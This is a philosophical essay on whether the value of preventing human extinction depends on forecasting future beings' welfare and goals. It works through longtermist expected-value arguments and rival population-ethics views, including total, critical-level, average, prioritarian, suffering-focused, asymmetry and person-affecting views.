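# Does the case for preventing human extinction depend on predicting what future beings will value?

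## The question and the standard argument

Human extinction would be the permanent end of humanity, including any descendants who might differ greatly from us. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible for the billions of deaths alone, but many philosophers think those deaths are the smaller part of the loss. Mogensen (2023) remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that those billions will die in any case. Extinction differs from their ordinary deaths in that nobody would come after them. Without it, a great many people could, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

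This thought is central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson takes a more precise version from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, on which the morally best option in at least some of the most important decisions people face today is whichever is best for the long-term future. For a longtermist, the case for preventing extinction depends on what the future would be worth if humanity survived. That seems to depend on future agents, the beings, human or not, whose choices will shape the long-term future.

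Two of the best-known defenders of humanity's survival are careful to claim only that the future could be very good. Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that our descendants "might, I believe, make the further future very good". Mogensen points out that "might" falls far short of "will". Parfit (2017) later wrote that life can be wonderful as well as terrible, and that future humans or their successors "may achieve" great goods that we cannot yet imagine. In *The Precipice*, a book on the risks that threaten humanity's future, Ord (2020) writes of what we could achieve if all goes well. His topic, in a phrase that Mogensen quotes, is "potential, not prophecy". Ord says that his optimism moved him to write the book, but a pessimist could accept everything he writes about our potential and still predict that people will squander it.

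The standard argument has a gap because it doesn't establish how likely a good future is. A lottery ticket's value depends on the odds of winning as well as the jackpot, and the odds would matter even more if some tickets carried ruinous debts. Survival may be similar, since it could lead to a very bad future as well as a very good one.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity, or its descendants, will cease to exist. Existential risk is a broader category. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which much of the later literature repeats, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines it more briefly as a risk of destroying humanity's longterm potential. He says this could happen while people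 live on, if civilisation collapsed beyond recovery or the world settled into a dystopia with no way out.

An observer with no moral opinions could tell, at least in clear cases, whether humanity had gone extinct, but not whether a surviving civilisation had suffered an existential catastrophe, because that requires judging which developments are "desirable". Suppose a single stable empire governs the planet for a million years. Two people could agree on every fact of its history, yet one might think it ruined humanity's prospects and the other that it fulfilled them.

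In Bostrom's definition, the word "desirable" qualifies only the second half, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe however the future would otherwise have gone. This puts extinction in the same class as losses that are bad by definition, and a reader can easily assume that extinction also destroys something desirable, which is the claim in dispute.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential or lost expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The choice can affect whether extinction counts as a catastrophe. Suppose humanity's future will very probably be dreadful but has a slim chance of being splendid. Extinction would destroy the potential for splendour, so it would be a catastrophe by the first definition, but it might raise the expected value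 of the world.

The word "survival" can carry a moral judgement. Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which became a standard statement of the longtermist case, uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have. Mogensen mentions another possible usage, in which strange descendants count as human if they came to differ from us through changes we could endorse, above all changes in values. On either usage, a civilisation of worthless or hostile successors would not count as survival. This makes survival look better but harder to predict, because predicting it now requires predicting our successors' values.

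### The standard argument

In 2003 Bostrom drew attention to how many beings the future could hold, particularly if our descendants settle other planets. In a 2013 paper he estimated the stakes conservatively, counting only the people who could live on Earth over the next billion years and leaving out space settlement and minds running on computers. Even so, he found that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 1 in 100 million, and a hundred times a million lives is 100 million lives, so the figure implies about 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives still to come.

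Beckstead counts years instead of lives. He gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, a figure he means to be low. If our descendants last that long, he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that they will have spread among the stars and will go on for 100 trillion years, about as long as the longest-lived stars will burn. Multiplying the two gives a chance of 1 in 10,000, and

1/10,000 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years.

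Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds about 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead compares this with a worldwide success that makes the current century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That success would add the value of one extra century, while the cut in risk adds a hundred expected centuries, so he concludes that the cut is at least a hundred times better, leaving aside the success's indirect effects on later generations.

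Beckstead explicitly states the principles he uses to assign value to future years. He assumes that each period of history adds its own value, mostly independently of how other periods go, and that a period with people leading good lives in a well-ordered society is better than an empty one. He also assumes that it does not matter when a period occurs, and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. None of these principles is a prediction, though philosophers have disputed several of them.

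Beckstead's comparison also depends on the assumption that future periods will go, on average, at least as well as the present one. He supports this by writing that if our descendants built a vast civilisation and kept a decent portion of the good aspects of our values, future periods would on average be much better than ours. This is a conditional forecast about what future agents will value, and the chapter spends only a few lines on it. Elsewhere in the dissertation he recommends reducing existential risk on the ground that it works "even if we know very little" about the far future. The two remarks are compatible, but only narrowly. A person can be ignorant of nearly every detail of the far future and still have reason to think it will be good on average. Without that reason, we can't tell from the count of 10,000 years whether those years would be good or miserable.

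Other versions of the calculation state the condition explicitly. *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article, arrives at Beckstead's 10 billion years and values them on the supposition that life will be, on average, about as good as it is now. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, quotes Greaves and MacAskill making the corresponding assumption about lives, that people will on average have significantly positive welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. On a broad reading, such as Brauner and Grosse-Holz's in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, it includes pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences, and more complex values. According to the preprint, the standard argument combines a claim about magnitude, that an enormous amount is at stake, with a claim about sign, that the amount is positive. Beckstead's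 and Bostrom's figures measure only magnitude, because they use numbers of years and lives as stand-ins for value, and those numbers can't be negative.

The diagnosis seems right, but it does not refute the argument. Someone with good reason to believe the claim about sign can use Beckstead's figures unchanged.

### The basic formula

A little algebra makes the missing premise visible. Let p be the probability that humanity goes extinct before some date, S the expected value of the future if it survives past that date, and E the expected value of the future if it does not. The expected value of the whole prospect is then

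p × E + (1 − p) × S.

If some project lowers p by an amount d and changes nothing else, the prospect improves by

d × (S − E).

The term d is a change in probability, so a project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% has a d of 0.01. S is a probability-weighted average over all the ways survival might turn out, including those in which humanity dies out later. Mogensen stresses that the date can be quite near without making the future short, since S covers everything after it. The formula leaves out the past because the value of preventing extinction depends only on what can still turn out differently. Parfit wondered about something broader, whether human history as a whole will have been worth it.

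E is easy to overlook because writers so often set it at zero. Beckstead can set it close to zero because extinction adds no further years of civilisation. But an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably leave most other animals alive, as Mogensen notes, and their welfare would still count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that another civilisation might settle space in our place, whether from another species on Earth, from elsewhere in the universe or from an artificial intelligence that humans had built and failed to control.

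Take the project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. Suppose that survival leads with a probability of 70% to a good future worth +100 and with a probability of 30% to a bad one worth −50, in whatever units a moral theory supplies, and let E be zero. Then

S = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55,

and the project is worth 0.01 × 55 = 0.55. Now make the bad future worse, at −300, and leave the probabilities alone. S becomes 70 − 90 = −20, and the project does harm, worth −0.2, although a good future is still more than twice as likely as a bad one. So it is not enough to show that things will probably go well. One also has to know how bad the bad cases are. Finally, suppose that a world without humans would be worth −30. Since −20 − (−30) = 10, the project is worth +0.1 and is beneficial again, even though the future it protects is bad on average. Survival then has only to beat the alternative.

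The numbers are made up, and they would be very different under different moral theories. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by their total welfare, and someone who cares only about preventing suffering could look at the same two futures and disagree about whether S is positive or negative.

It is hard to say which surviving world S describes. Mogensen compares extinction to the death of a young woman who steps absent-mindedly in front of a bus. If we compare her death with a world in which the same crash only maimed her and she died a few weeks later, her death hardly looks like a loss. The sensible comparison is with a world in which the crash never happened. He proposes treating extinction the same way, by removing its cause as completely as possible while keeping as much of our actual history as possible. This excludes many of the ruined worlds that a near-miss would leave behind,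 and so removes part of the practical difference between thinking about extinction and thinking about existential risk. The approach suits an asteroid better than climate change, because much of the warming is already under way and no realistic alternative is free of it.

The formula also holds only if the project changes nothing but p, which is rarely true of real projects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that efforts against extinction often also promote peace and international coordination, or prevent smaller catastrophes from which humanity would recover, but with a worse future. These effects change S and need to be assessed separately.

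### Sign, size and goals

Someone who uses the formula may need to know whether S − E is above or below zero. This question of sign determines whether lowering extinction risk helps or harms. Roger Crisp isolates it in *Pessimism about the Future* by imagining an asteroid that would destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent any from evolving again, which removes earthly life from E. An optimist thinks the impact would be bad overall, a pessimist thinks it would be good, and an agnostic declines to judge. Crisp argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two positions. Parfit's remarks suggest that our successors may in time eradicate suffering, but on Crisp's account the optimist must also claim that they will.

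Even if S − E is positive, preventing extinction may not deserve priority over other things people could do. Judging that requires at least a rough estimate of the size of S − E. Beckstead compares a small cut in extinction risk, which adds an expected hundred centuries, with a project that doubles the value of the present century. If the average future century were a hundredth as good as ours, the two would be equally valuable. If it were a thousandth as good, the future would still be good on balance, but the rival project would be ten times as valuable as the cut in risk.

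Preventing extinction can compete with efforts to improve the long-term future as well as with helping people alive now. Beckstead thinks that small, lasting improvements in the course of history, such as teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, could matter as much as preventing catastrophe. In the example above, with S at 55 and the risk of extinction at 10%, raising S by one unit is worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.55 gained by cutting the risk to 9%. The formula doesn't show whether raising S by a unit would take as few resources as cutting the risk. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a later paper by Ord, provides a more general way to compare such changes by treating the value of the future as the area under a curve.

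The goals of future agents are evidence about sign or size. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use them this way when they consider whether future agents will have the power to shape the world as they prefer, and whether their preferences will resemble our reflected preferences, the ones we would hold after ideal reflection with full information. If future agents are powerful and want what we would want on reflection, that is a reason to expect a high S. But goals alone are not enough to predict S, because agents with admirable aims may lack the means to achieve them, and agents without cruel aims can still do great harm. Animals suffer in factory farms, for example, though people built the farms for meat and hardly any of them wanted animals to suffer. A useful forecast of goals would therefore have to cover what future agents are indifferent to as well as what they want, and the welfare of beings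 who have no power over the outcome.

It may be possible to extrapolate welfare directly, without predicting goals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also try this, projecting the present lives of humans, farmed animals and wild animals onto a civilisation spread across many planets. They find it unclear whether the result is positive or negative. Even this projection relies on goals at one point. They expect farmed animals to become fewer relative to humans, partly because meat substitutes may become cheaper and partly because people may come to care more about animals.

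## Views that value survival for the welfare it brings

Even a perfect forecast of future welfare would not settle whether survival is good. Suppose we knew that if humanity survives, a trillion more people will live, each with 5 units of happiness and 3 units of suffering over a lifetime, and that if humanity dies out, none of them will live. Assume for now that animals fare the same either way, so that S is the value of those trillion lives and E is zero. People who accept these figures and agree that only welfare matters can still disagree about whether S is positive.

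| View | What counts | One added life | Is survival good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of welfare | 5 − 3 = +2 | Yes |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, with a level of 3 | Welfare above the level | 2 − 3 = −1 | No |
| Average utilitarianism, with a past average of 1 | Mean welfare of all who ever live | Raises the mean | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | Welfare, with extra weight for the worse off | Above 0 | Yes |
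| Double weight on suffering | Happiness minus twice the suffering | 5 − 6 = −1 | No |
| Negative utilitarianism | Suffering alone | −3 | No |
| Procreation asymmetry | Lives not worth living | Neutral | Neither better nor worse |

These are rival views in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Their supporters also need different information from a forecast.

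### Total and critical-level utilitarianism

For a total utilitarian, survival in the example is worth 2 × 10¹² units. Twice as many lives would be worth twice as much, which is why calculations like Bostrom's and Beckstead's give such large results. To know whether survival is good, a total utilitarian only has to know whether total welfare would be larger if we survived than if we went extinct.

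That sum is hard to estimate because it includes animals. Suppose farmers raise ten animals to feed each person over a lifetime, and each animal's life is worth −0.3. Each human life then adds +2 for the person and −3 for the animals, so the trillion lives together are worth −10¹². Wild animals count too. Mogensen cites estimates that populations of land vertebrate species shrank by an average of 28% over forty years, and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. This decline counts against human civilisation if those animals had lives worth living, and in its favour if their lives were mostly miserable. The sum could change again in about a billion years, when a brightening Sun will threaten the whole biosphere and perhaps only our descendants could protect it.

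Total utilitarians also face what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Mogensen thinks choosing between a world of flourishing humans and one with many more wild animals, whose lives may be barely worth living, could partly be a choice of this kind.

Some philosophers still add up welfare across lives but give each life a pair of numbers (a, b), where a measures higher goods such as autonomy and understanding, and b measures lower pleasures. They rank totals by a and use b only to break ties. On this lexical version of total utilitarianism, no number of lives at (0, 1) could be better than a single life at (100, 0), and no number of lives at (0, −1) could outweigh that life.

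So if farmed animals' lives are only slightly bad, the best human lives might justify any number of them. Mogensen considers broiler chickens. One writer he quotes thinks they have the most wretched lives of all farm animals, but Norwood and Lusk, who studied the evidence on farm animal welfare, concluded that broiler farms do not cause large-scale suffering. On the lexical view, a forecaster would not have to estimate the number of chickens, provided that their suffering belongs entirely to the lower dimension. Anyone who thinks severe pain matters as much as the higher goods will deny that it does.

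Critical-level utilitarians avoid the repugnant conclusion more directly. They subtract a fixed amount c from each life before adding, so that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. For n lives with average welfare w,

S = n × (w − c).

With c at 3, the trillion lives have a total value of −10¹², even though each is worth living. The philosopher John Broome holds a view of this type. Bykvist (2007) explains that Broome sets the level above that of a life that is neutral for the person who lives it, and according to *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, he also takes the level to be vague. Broome would therefore need to know where the level lies, in addition to having a forecast of welfare. He leans towards thinking that the loss of future generations would be bad, but he has not asserted it.

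Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can favor creating miserable people over creating a larger number of people with positive welfare. With a critical level of 3, our trillion people at +2 contribute −1 each, or −10¹² in all. Ten billion people with miserable lives at −7 would contribute −10 each, or −10¹¹ in all. This is a smaller loss, so it would be better to create the miserable people.

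With a critical level, the value of a future also depends on how many lives its welfare is divided among. If c is 3, a single life worth 10 contributes 7, but two lives worth 5 each together contribute only 4. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy in which minds copied from human brains run on computers, and copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. Such a copy could hardly reach a positive critical level, even if it enjoyed its existence. Mogensen concludes that a critical-level utilitarian would consider Hanson's future a moral catastrophe, though a total utilitarian might welcome it.

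Most wild animals probably fall below the level too, so humanity's destruction of wildlife would, oddly, count in favour of our survival. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson propose a lower level for species whose members have less unified lives, and a level of zero for animals that live only in the present. But this brings back the repugnant conclusion, because enough ants with barely good lives would be better than any population of happy humans.

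### Average utilitarianism and the background population

For an average utilitarian, the value of a world is the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Our trillion lives at +2 would raise that average if past lives averaged 1, but lower it if past lives averaged 3. So the forecaster has to compare the future with the past, and the number of future people seems to matter little. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) illustrate this with a world of 10¹⁰ people, all at welfare 1. An average utilitarian would rather raise all of them to 2 than add any number of new people at 1.5.

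Tarsney and Thomas argue that this changes once we include the background population, meaning the lives that will be there whatever we choose. Some algebra makes the point. Suppose the background contains N lives with average welfare z, and we add n lives with average welfare w. The overall average changes by

n × (w − z) / (N + n).

When N is tiny compared with n, this change is close to w − z, and adding more people makes almost no difference. When N is much larger than n, the change is close to n × (w − z) / N, and doubling n doubles it. In that case, an average utilitarian ranks the options almost exactly as a critical-level utilitarian with a level of z would. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the same holds for variable-value theories. The survey article *Population Ethics* describes these theories as approximating the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

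The background population doesn't always have to be very large. An earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020), includes a formula for the size at which an average utilitarian must agree with the critical-level view. If the choice is between raising 10 billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and adding a trillion people at 1.5, and all the background lives have welfare zero, the formula gives about 3.4 billion background lives. That is far fewer than the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. With more background lives than that, the average utilitarian prefers to add the trillion people.

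The real background is probably much bigger, because animals have welfare too. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives

10¹¹ × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10⁷ = 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals.

A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that it is fair to count a mouse for less than a person, but even when they weight each mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, they still get about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population.

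They then calculate how much present welfare an average utilitarian should sacrifice to lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, which they define as any event that drastically reduces the future population. In their example, 10¹⁰ people live now at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2 will follow if there is no catastrophe, the background population has an average welfare of zero, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. With no background population, their figures imply that lowering that chance by one in 100 million is worth about two millionths of 1% of present welfare. With a background population of 10¹³ it is worth 0.004%, and with 10²⁰ it is worth about 20%, almost exactly what a critical-level utilitarian with a critical level of zero would sacrifice.

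An average utilitarian could resist by counting only the lives that our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who share this rule can work against each other. Suppose Ann, who chooses first, can create either one person at welfare 0 who will die before Bob chooses, or one person at −1 who will live past his choice. Bob can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that finished life and create the one person at 6, for an average of 3 over the lives Ann counts. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will count that life and create the three people at 5, because they raise the average more. Ann's average will then be 3.5. So she creates the person at −1, although both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5. Tarsney and Thomas leave readers to judge how damaging this is, but it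 suggests that ignoring past lives creates a problem for average utilitarians.

If the convergence argument is right, average utilitarians must care about the size of the future, but survival is good on their view only if future welfare is above the background average. Tarsney and Thomas assume that it will be. They think the background average may be slightly negative if most background lives belong to small animals that die young, but they have no idea what it would be if most belong to advanced alien civilisations. Our trillion lives at +2 would make the universe worse if the background average were 3, while a trillion lives at −1 would make it better if the background average were −2.

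Parfit objected to average utilitarianism with a case like the last one, in which tyrants torture most people and would torture any new children slightly less. Average utilitarianism implies that it would be better to have the children, which most population ethicists find absurd. Mogensen and his colleagues, however, found that when non-philosophers compared concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding miserable people if this raised the average. The researchers also found that people mildly disapproved of the idea when asked about it in the abstract.

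### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. They apply a function f to each person's lifetime welfare and add up the results, where f(0) = 0 and the slope of f falls as welfare rises. Since f(2) is positive, our trillion identical lives make the world better.

But the average would also be 2 if half the people were at +10 and half at −6. Suppose a crude f leaves positive welfare unchanged and doubles negative welfare. Each pair of lives, one from each half, then contributes 10 − 12 = −2, so prioritarianism counts survival as bad even though total welfare is still 2 × 10¹². A prioritarian would therefore have to predict how welfare will be spread between people, especially how many lives will fall below zero and how far.

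Egalitarians think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Extinction would prevent the inequalities that would arise if people continued to be born, but Mogensen notes that whether this gives egalitarians a reason to welcome it depends on how we measure inequality. Suppose one population has two people, with welfare levels of 10 and 20, and another has one person at 10 and 999 people at 20. If we add up the differences between every pair, the larger population is much worse, because it contains 999 unequal pairs instead of one. If we use the Gini coefficient, which averages the differences, inequality is about 0.17 in the smaller population and 0.0005 in the larger. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests a different response, which is to count equality between two people as a positive good. This favors the larger population, because it contains 498,501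 pairs of equals and the smaller one contains none.

Mogensen finds the assumptions behind the egalitarian argument credible, at least for people who accept this kind of egalitarianism. But few egalitarians think only equality matters, so most would still have to weigh equality against the welfare of the people who would live. Tarsney and Thomas show that several egalitarian theories, including some that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare, come to agree with prioritarianism when the background population is large. How much priority these theories give to the worse off then depends on how welfare is distributed in that population.

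### Giving suffering more weight

Someone with a suffering-focused view gives much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If suffering counts double, each life in the example, with 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, is worth −1 instead of +2. The value becomes negative when a unit of suffering counts for more than 5/3 as much as a unit of happiness. Someone with this view therefore needs separate forecasts of happiness and suffering, since a net value of +2 could come from 2 units of happiness and no suffering or from 102 units of happiness and 100 of suffering.

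Mogensen suggests that the extra weight on suffering may belong in the theory of how well an individual life goes. If so, it would be compatible with any of the population theories in this section. For example, a total utilitarian who counts suffering double would judge that our trillion people have lives not worth living, and would therefore oppose survival.

Negative utilitarians go further and count only suffering, so one outcome is worse than another whenever it contains more total suffering. Mogensen connects the view with a remark by Karl Popper about pain and pleasure, though Popper later rejected this reading. In the example, survival is worth −3 × 10¹² on this view, and no amount of extra happiness could make its value positive.

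In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart raised what is still the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism. He imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Since everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on, a negative utilitarian must apparently think it better to use the weapon and regard the "world-exploder" who uses it as humanity's saviour. Most people take this as a sign that the theory is seriously flawed.

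Mogensen, following Simon Knutsson, replies that the argument isn't valid as it stands, because human extinction would leave animals behind, and they might suffer more in a world without humans. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since negative utilitarians still have to approve of a weapon that would painlessly end all sentient life. Smart nearly made this point when he remarked that the world-exploder would save the animals from suffering as well.

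The reply changes what a negative utilitarian needs to know about human extinction. Our trillion people will suffer 3 × 10¹² units. If they would also prevent 4 × 10¹² units of wild animal suffering that nobody else would prevent, their survival would be better than extinction, but it could be far worse if they would spread farming or wildlife to other planets. So a negative utilitarian has to predict how future people will treat other creatures, and therefore how much they will care about those creatures.

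Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, compares total utilitarianism with a family of asymmetric views and argues that uncertainty between them makes it hard to judge the value of even a single possible future. Rozendal adds that efforts to prevent extinction might be worthwhile even if the future would be worse than extinction, because they also help prevent catastrophes that humanity would survive.

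### The procreation asymmetry

Many people think the fact that a child would be happy gives a couple no moral reason to have it. Broome describes a couple who could have a child with a good life but remain childless because their own lives will be better that way. Few people would think they are acting wrongly. We think the child's happiness gave them no reason to have it, rather than a reason that their own interests outweighed. But if the child would be miserable, that does seem to count against having it. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

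The asymmetry applies to whole lives, so the 3 units of suffering in each of our trillion lives do not count separately. Each life is worth living overall, so adding it is neutral. But any real future would contain some lives that are not worth living, so several philosophers have inferred that the asymmetry supports extinction. Nils Holtug imagines people deciding whether to carry on the human race. At least a few of their many descendants would be miserable, which counts against having children, and the happiness of the rest does not count in favor, so it seems to follow that humanity should end.

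Holtug assumes that combining something bad with something neutral always makes the outcome worse. Mogensen, building on Broome, explains why someone who accepts the asymmetry should reject this assumption. His examples involve two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. In the outcome (5, none), Afryea has welfare 5 and Beom-seok never exists, while in (5, 1) Afryea has welfare 5 and Beom-seok has welfare 1.

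"Neutral" has to mean that the outcomes with and without Beom-seok are incommensurate, so that neither is better and they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, (5, 5) and (5, 6) would both be exactly as good as (5, none), and therefore as good as each other, although (5, 6) is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. Steele, in *Neutrality and longtermism*, treats this reading as common ground in the debate.

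1. (5, 1) is not worse than (5, none), because it only adds a life worth living.
2. (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same people exist, their total welfare rises from 6 to 8, and they are equally well off.
3. So (4, 4) is not worse than (5, none). If it were, (5, none) would be better than (4, 4) and hence better than (5, 1), which contradicts step 1.

In (4, 4), Afryea has one unit of welfare less than in (5, none), which is bad, and Beom-seok has gained a life worth living, which is supposed to be neutral. Yet (4, 4) is not worse than (5, none). In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up bad things and neutralise them.

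The same reasoning works when the bad thing is a life not worth living. Mogensen uses a variation by Tomi Francis, which adds a third person, Csaba. The outcome (5, 1, 1) is not worse than (5, none, none). But (5, −1, 5) seems better than (5, 1, 1), because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. So (5, −1, 5) is not worse than (5, none, none), even though it adds a miserable life. Holtug's inference therefore fails, because a few miserable descendants among many happy ones need not make survival worse than extinction.

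This argument still relies on a forecast. It works for a future population only if that population is better than some population in which the same people all have lives barely worth living. That seems plausible if good lives greatly outnumber bad ones. If half the people have welfare of +10 and half have −6, a total utilitarian would prefer this to everyone having +1, but a prioritarian might not. If total welfare is negative, this condition will seldom be met.

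Greedy neutrality can also cancel reasons in favour of survival. Suppose (5, none), (6, 1) and (5, 5) give the welfare of Afryea and then Beom-seok, where "none" means Beom-seok never exists. By neutrality, (5, 5) is not better than (5, none). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since total welfare is higher and the two people are equally well off. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, none). Adding Beom-seok's life cancels Afryea's gain of one unit, even though that life is worth living. Greedy neutrality might cancel other values too, such as human achievement or the worth of humanity itself, that someone who accepts the asymmetry could appeal to in defence of survival, even if every future life were excellent.

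Broome concludes that we should give up the idea that adding good lives is neutral. The idea was attractive partly because it seemed to let us ignore changes in population when we decide what to do. Harvard University's page *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"* explains that greedy neutrality doesn't allow this, because if new lives can offset other gains and losses, we have to keep track of them.

Johann Frick suggests that defenders of the asymmetry can avoid greediness if which of two outcomes is better can depend on what other options are available. On his view, (5, none) is better than (4, 4) when those are the only options, and (5, 1) becomes worse than (5, none) once (4, 4) is also available, because choosing (5, 1) would then be unjust to Beom-seok. Mogensen answers that these outcomes could come about naturally, without anyone choosing between them, and it is hard to see why an outcome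 should be worse just because someone chose it.

David Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He argues that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of happiness is bad only for someone who exists. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm if the life contains any suffering, so all our trillion people would be harmed, despite their 5 units of happiness. Mogensen again finds the assumption that combining something bad with something neutral gives a bad result overall. Benatar accepts that a life with 1 unit of happiness in each of two periods, and no suffering, is no worse than never existing. But a life with 5 units in one period and −1 in the other seems better than that life and, if so, is also no worse than never existing. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth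 accepting some pain for greater happiness later.

### When future goals matter

Every view discussed so far starts from facts about welfare, so how much a forecaster needs to know about future people's goals depends on what welfare is.

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more happiness than suffering. On this view, goals matter only through their effects on happiness and suffering. A civilisation devoted to mathematics is as good as one devoted to sport if its members and the other beings it affects are equally happy. A hedonist who could predict feelings directly would therefore not need to predict goals.

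On preference-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what they want, so forecasting people's welfare requires predicting what they will want. Suppose our trillion people are ascetics who want to endure hardship and care little about pleasure. A hedonist still counts 5 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Someone who accepts a preference-satisfaction theory might count much of the happiness as no gain, and the hardship as no loss because the ascetics wanted it.

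On such a theory, future people's lives can go well even if their wants don't resemble ours. A satisfied desire to count blades of grass could contribute as much to welfare as a satisfied desire for knowledge, if people held the two equally strongly. The forecaster therefore has to predict how well people's wants will match their circumstances. A civilisation could improve the match by giving people what they want, or by shaping them to want whatever they were going to get. Some will doubt that a future of the second kind would be just as good, and may take this as a reason to reject the theory.

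The choice of theory also affects whose goals count. Mogensen reports that many philosophers think a being matters morally only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but that others think having preferences may be enough, even without any experience. If the future contained vast numbers of digital minds that pursued goals but felt nothing, a hedonist would assign their lives no value. Someone who thinks preferences are enough might attribute most of the future's value to these minds' successes and failures.

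Preference-satisfaction theories create a further difficulty for suffering-focused views. Mogensen observes that outside hedonism it is much less obvious what the negative counterpart of well-being is. Frustrated desire is a natural candidate, but an unfulfilled wish to see a comet hardly seems to be the same kind of thing as agony. A negative utilitarian who counted frustrated desires would need to know which desires will go unmet and how strong they will be.

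## Views that value survival for other reasons

Some people think extinction would be terrible for reasons other than the loss of future happiness, such as that it would kill their children or that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Neither reason is about the trillions of people who might live later, so a case for survival based on either may seem not to depend on predictions about them.

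Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions on extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, above all because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad because something else of value is lost. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ended. Equivalence views are the most likely not to need a forecast of the far future, because they give that future no weight.

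### The people alive now

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we do. Creating a happy person adds nothing by itself, so Bostrom's and Beckstead's enormous numbers drop out. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would still cut short several billion lives. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what preventing those deaths would be worth. He took a world population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so that if everyone died tomorrow the loss would be

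7.6 billion × (70.5 − 38) = 247 billion years of life.

Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 each year, and supposed that spending a billion dollars a year would cut this risk by a hundredth. On these figures, a year's spending lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million and saves an expected 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. When he used ranges of values instead of single figures, the mean cost was $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He judged this worse value than the best global health programmes but better than extra health spending in rich countries.

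The estimated cost per life saved is very sensitive to the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay supposed a 1 in 10 chance that AI would kill everyone within fifty years, kept the assumption that a billion dollars would cut the risk by a hundredth, and got $125 per life saved. Another pointed out that most measures against extinction also prevent smaller catastrophes, which are much more likely, and thought this might raise the measures' value tenfold.

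So Lewis has to forecast the dangers of the coming decades and how well present people's remaining years will go. A critic doubted that the average human year is worth having. Lewis replied that Egypt was the only country in the latest World Values Survey where fewer than half of people called themselves happy. The critic answered that evolution may have disposed us to overrate our own lives. Their dispute is about people alive today, whom researchers can interview.

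If we include everyone who will exist whatever we do, it is harder to limit how far ahead we must forecast. A bomb set to explode in a thousand years would then do its victims a wrong that counts. But almost any choice alters who meets whom and when they conceive children. Handfield, in *A good exit*, reckons that after about a century any policy will have produced a set of people none of whom would otherwise have existed. Hardly anyone born after that would exist whatever we did. Someone who wants the bomb's victims to count must therefore care about whoever fills certain places in the future, not about particular people. Lewis concedes that this is hard to do.

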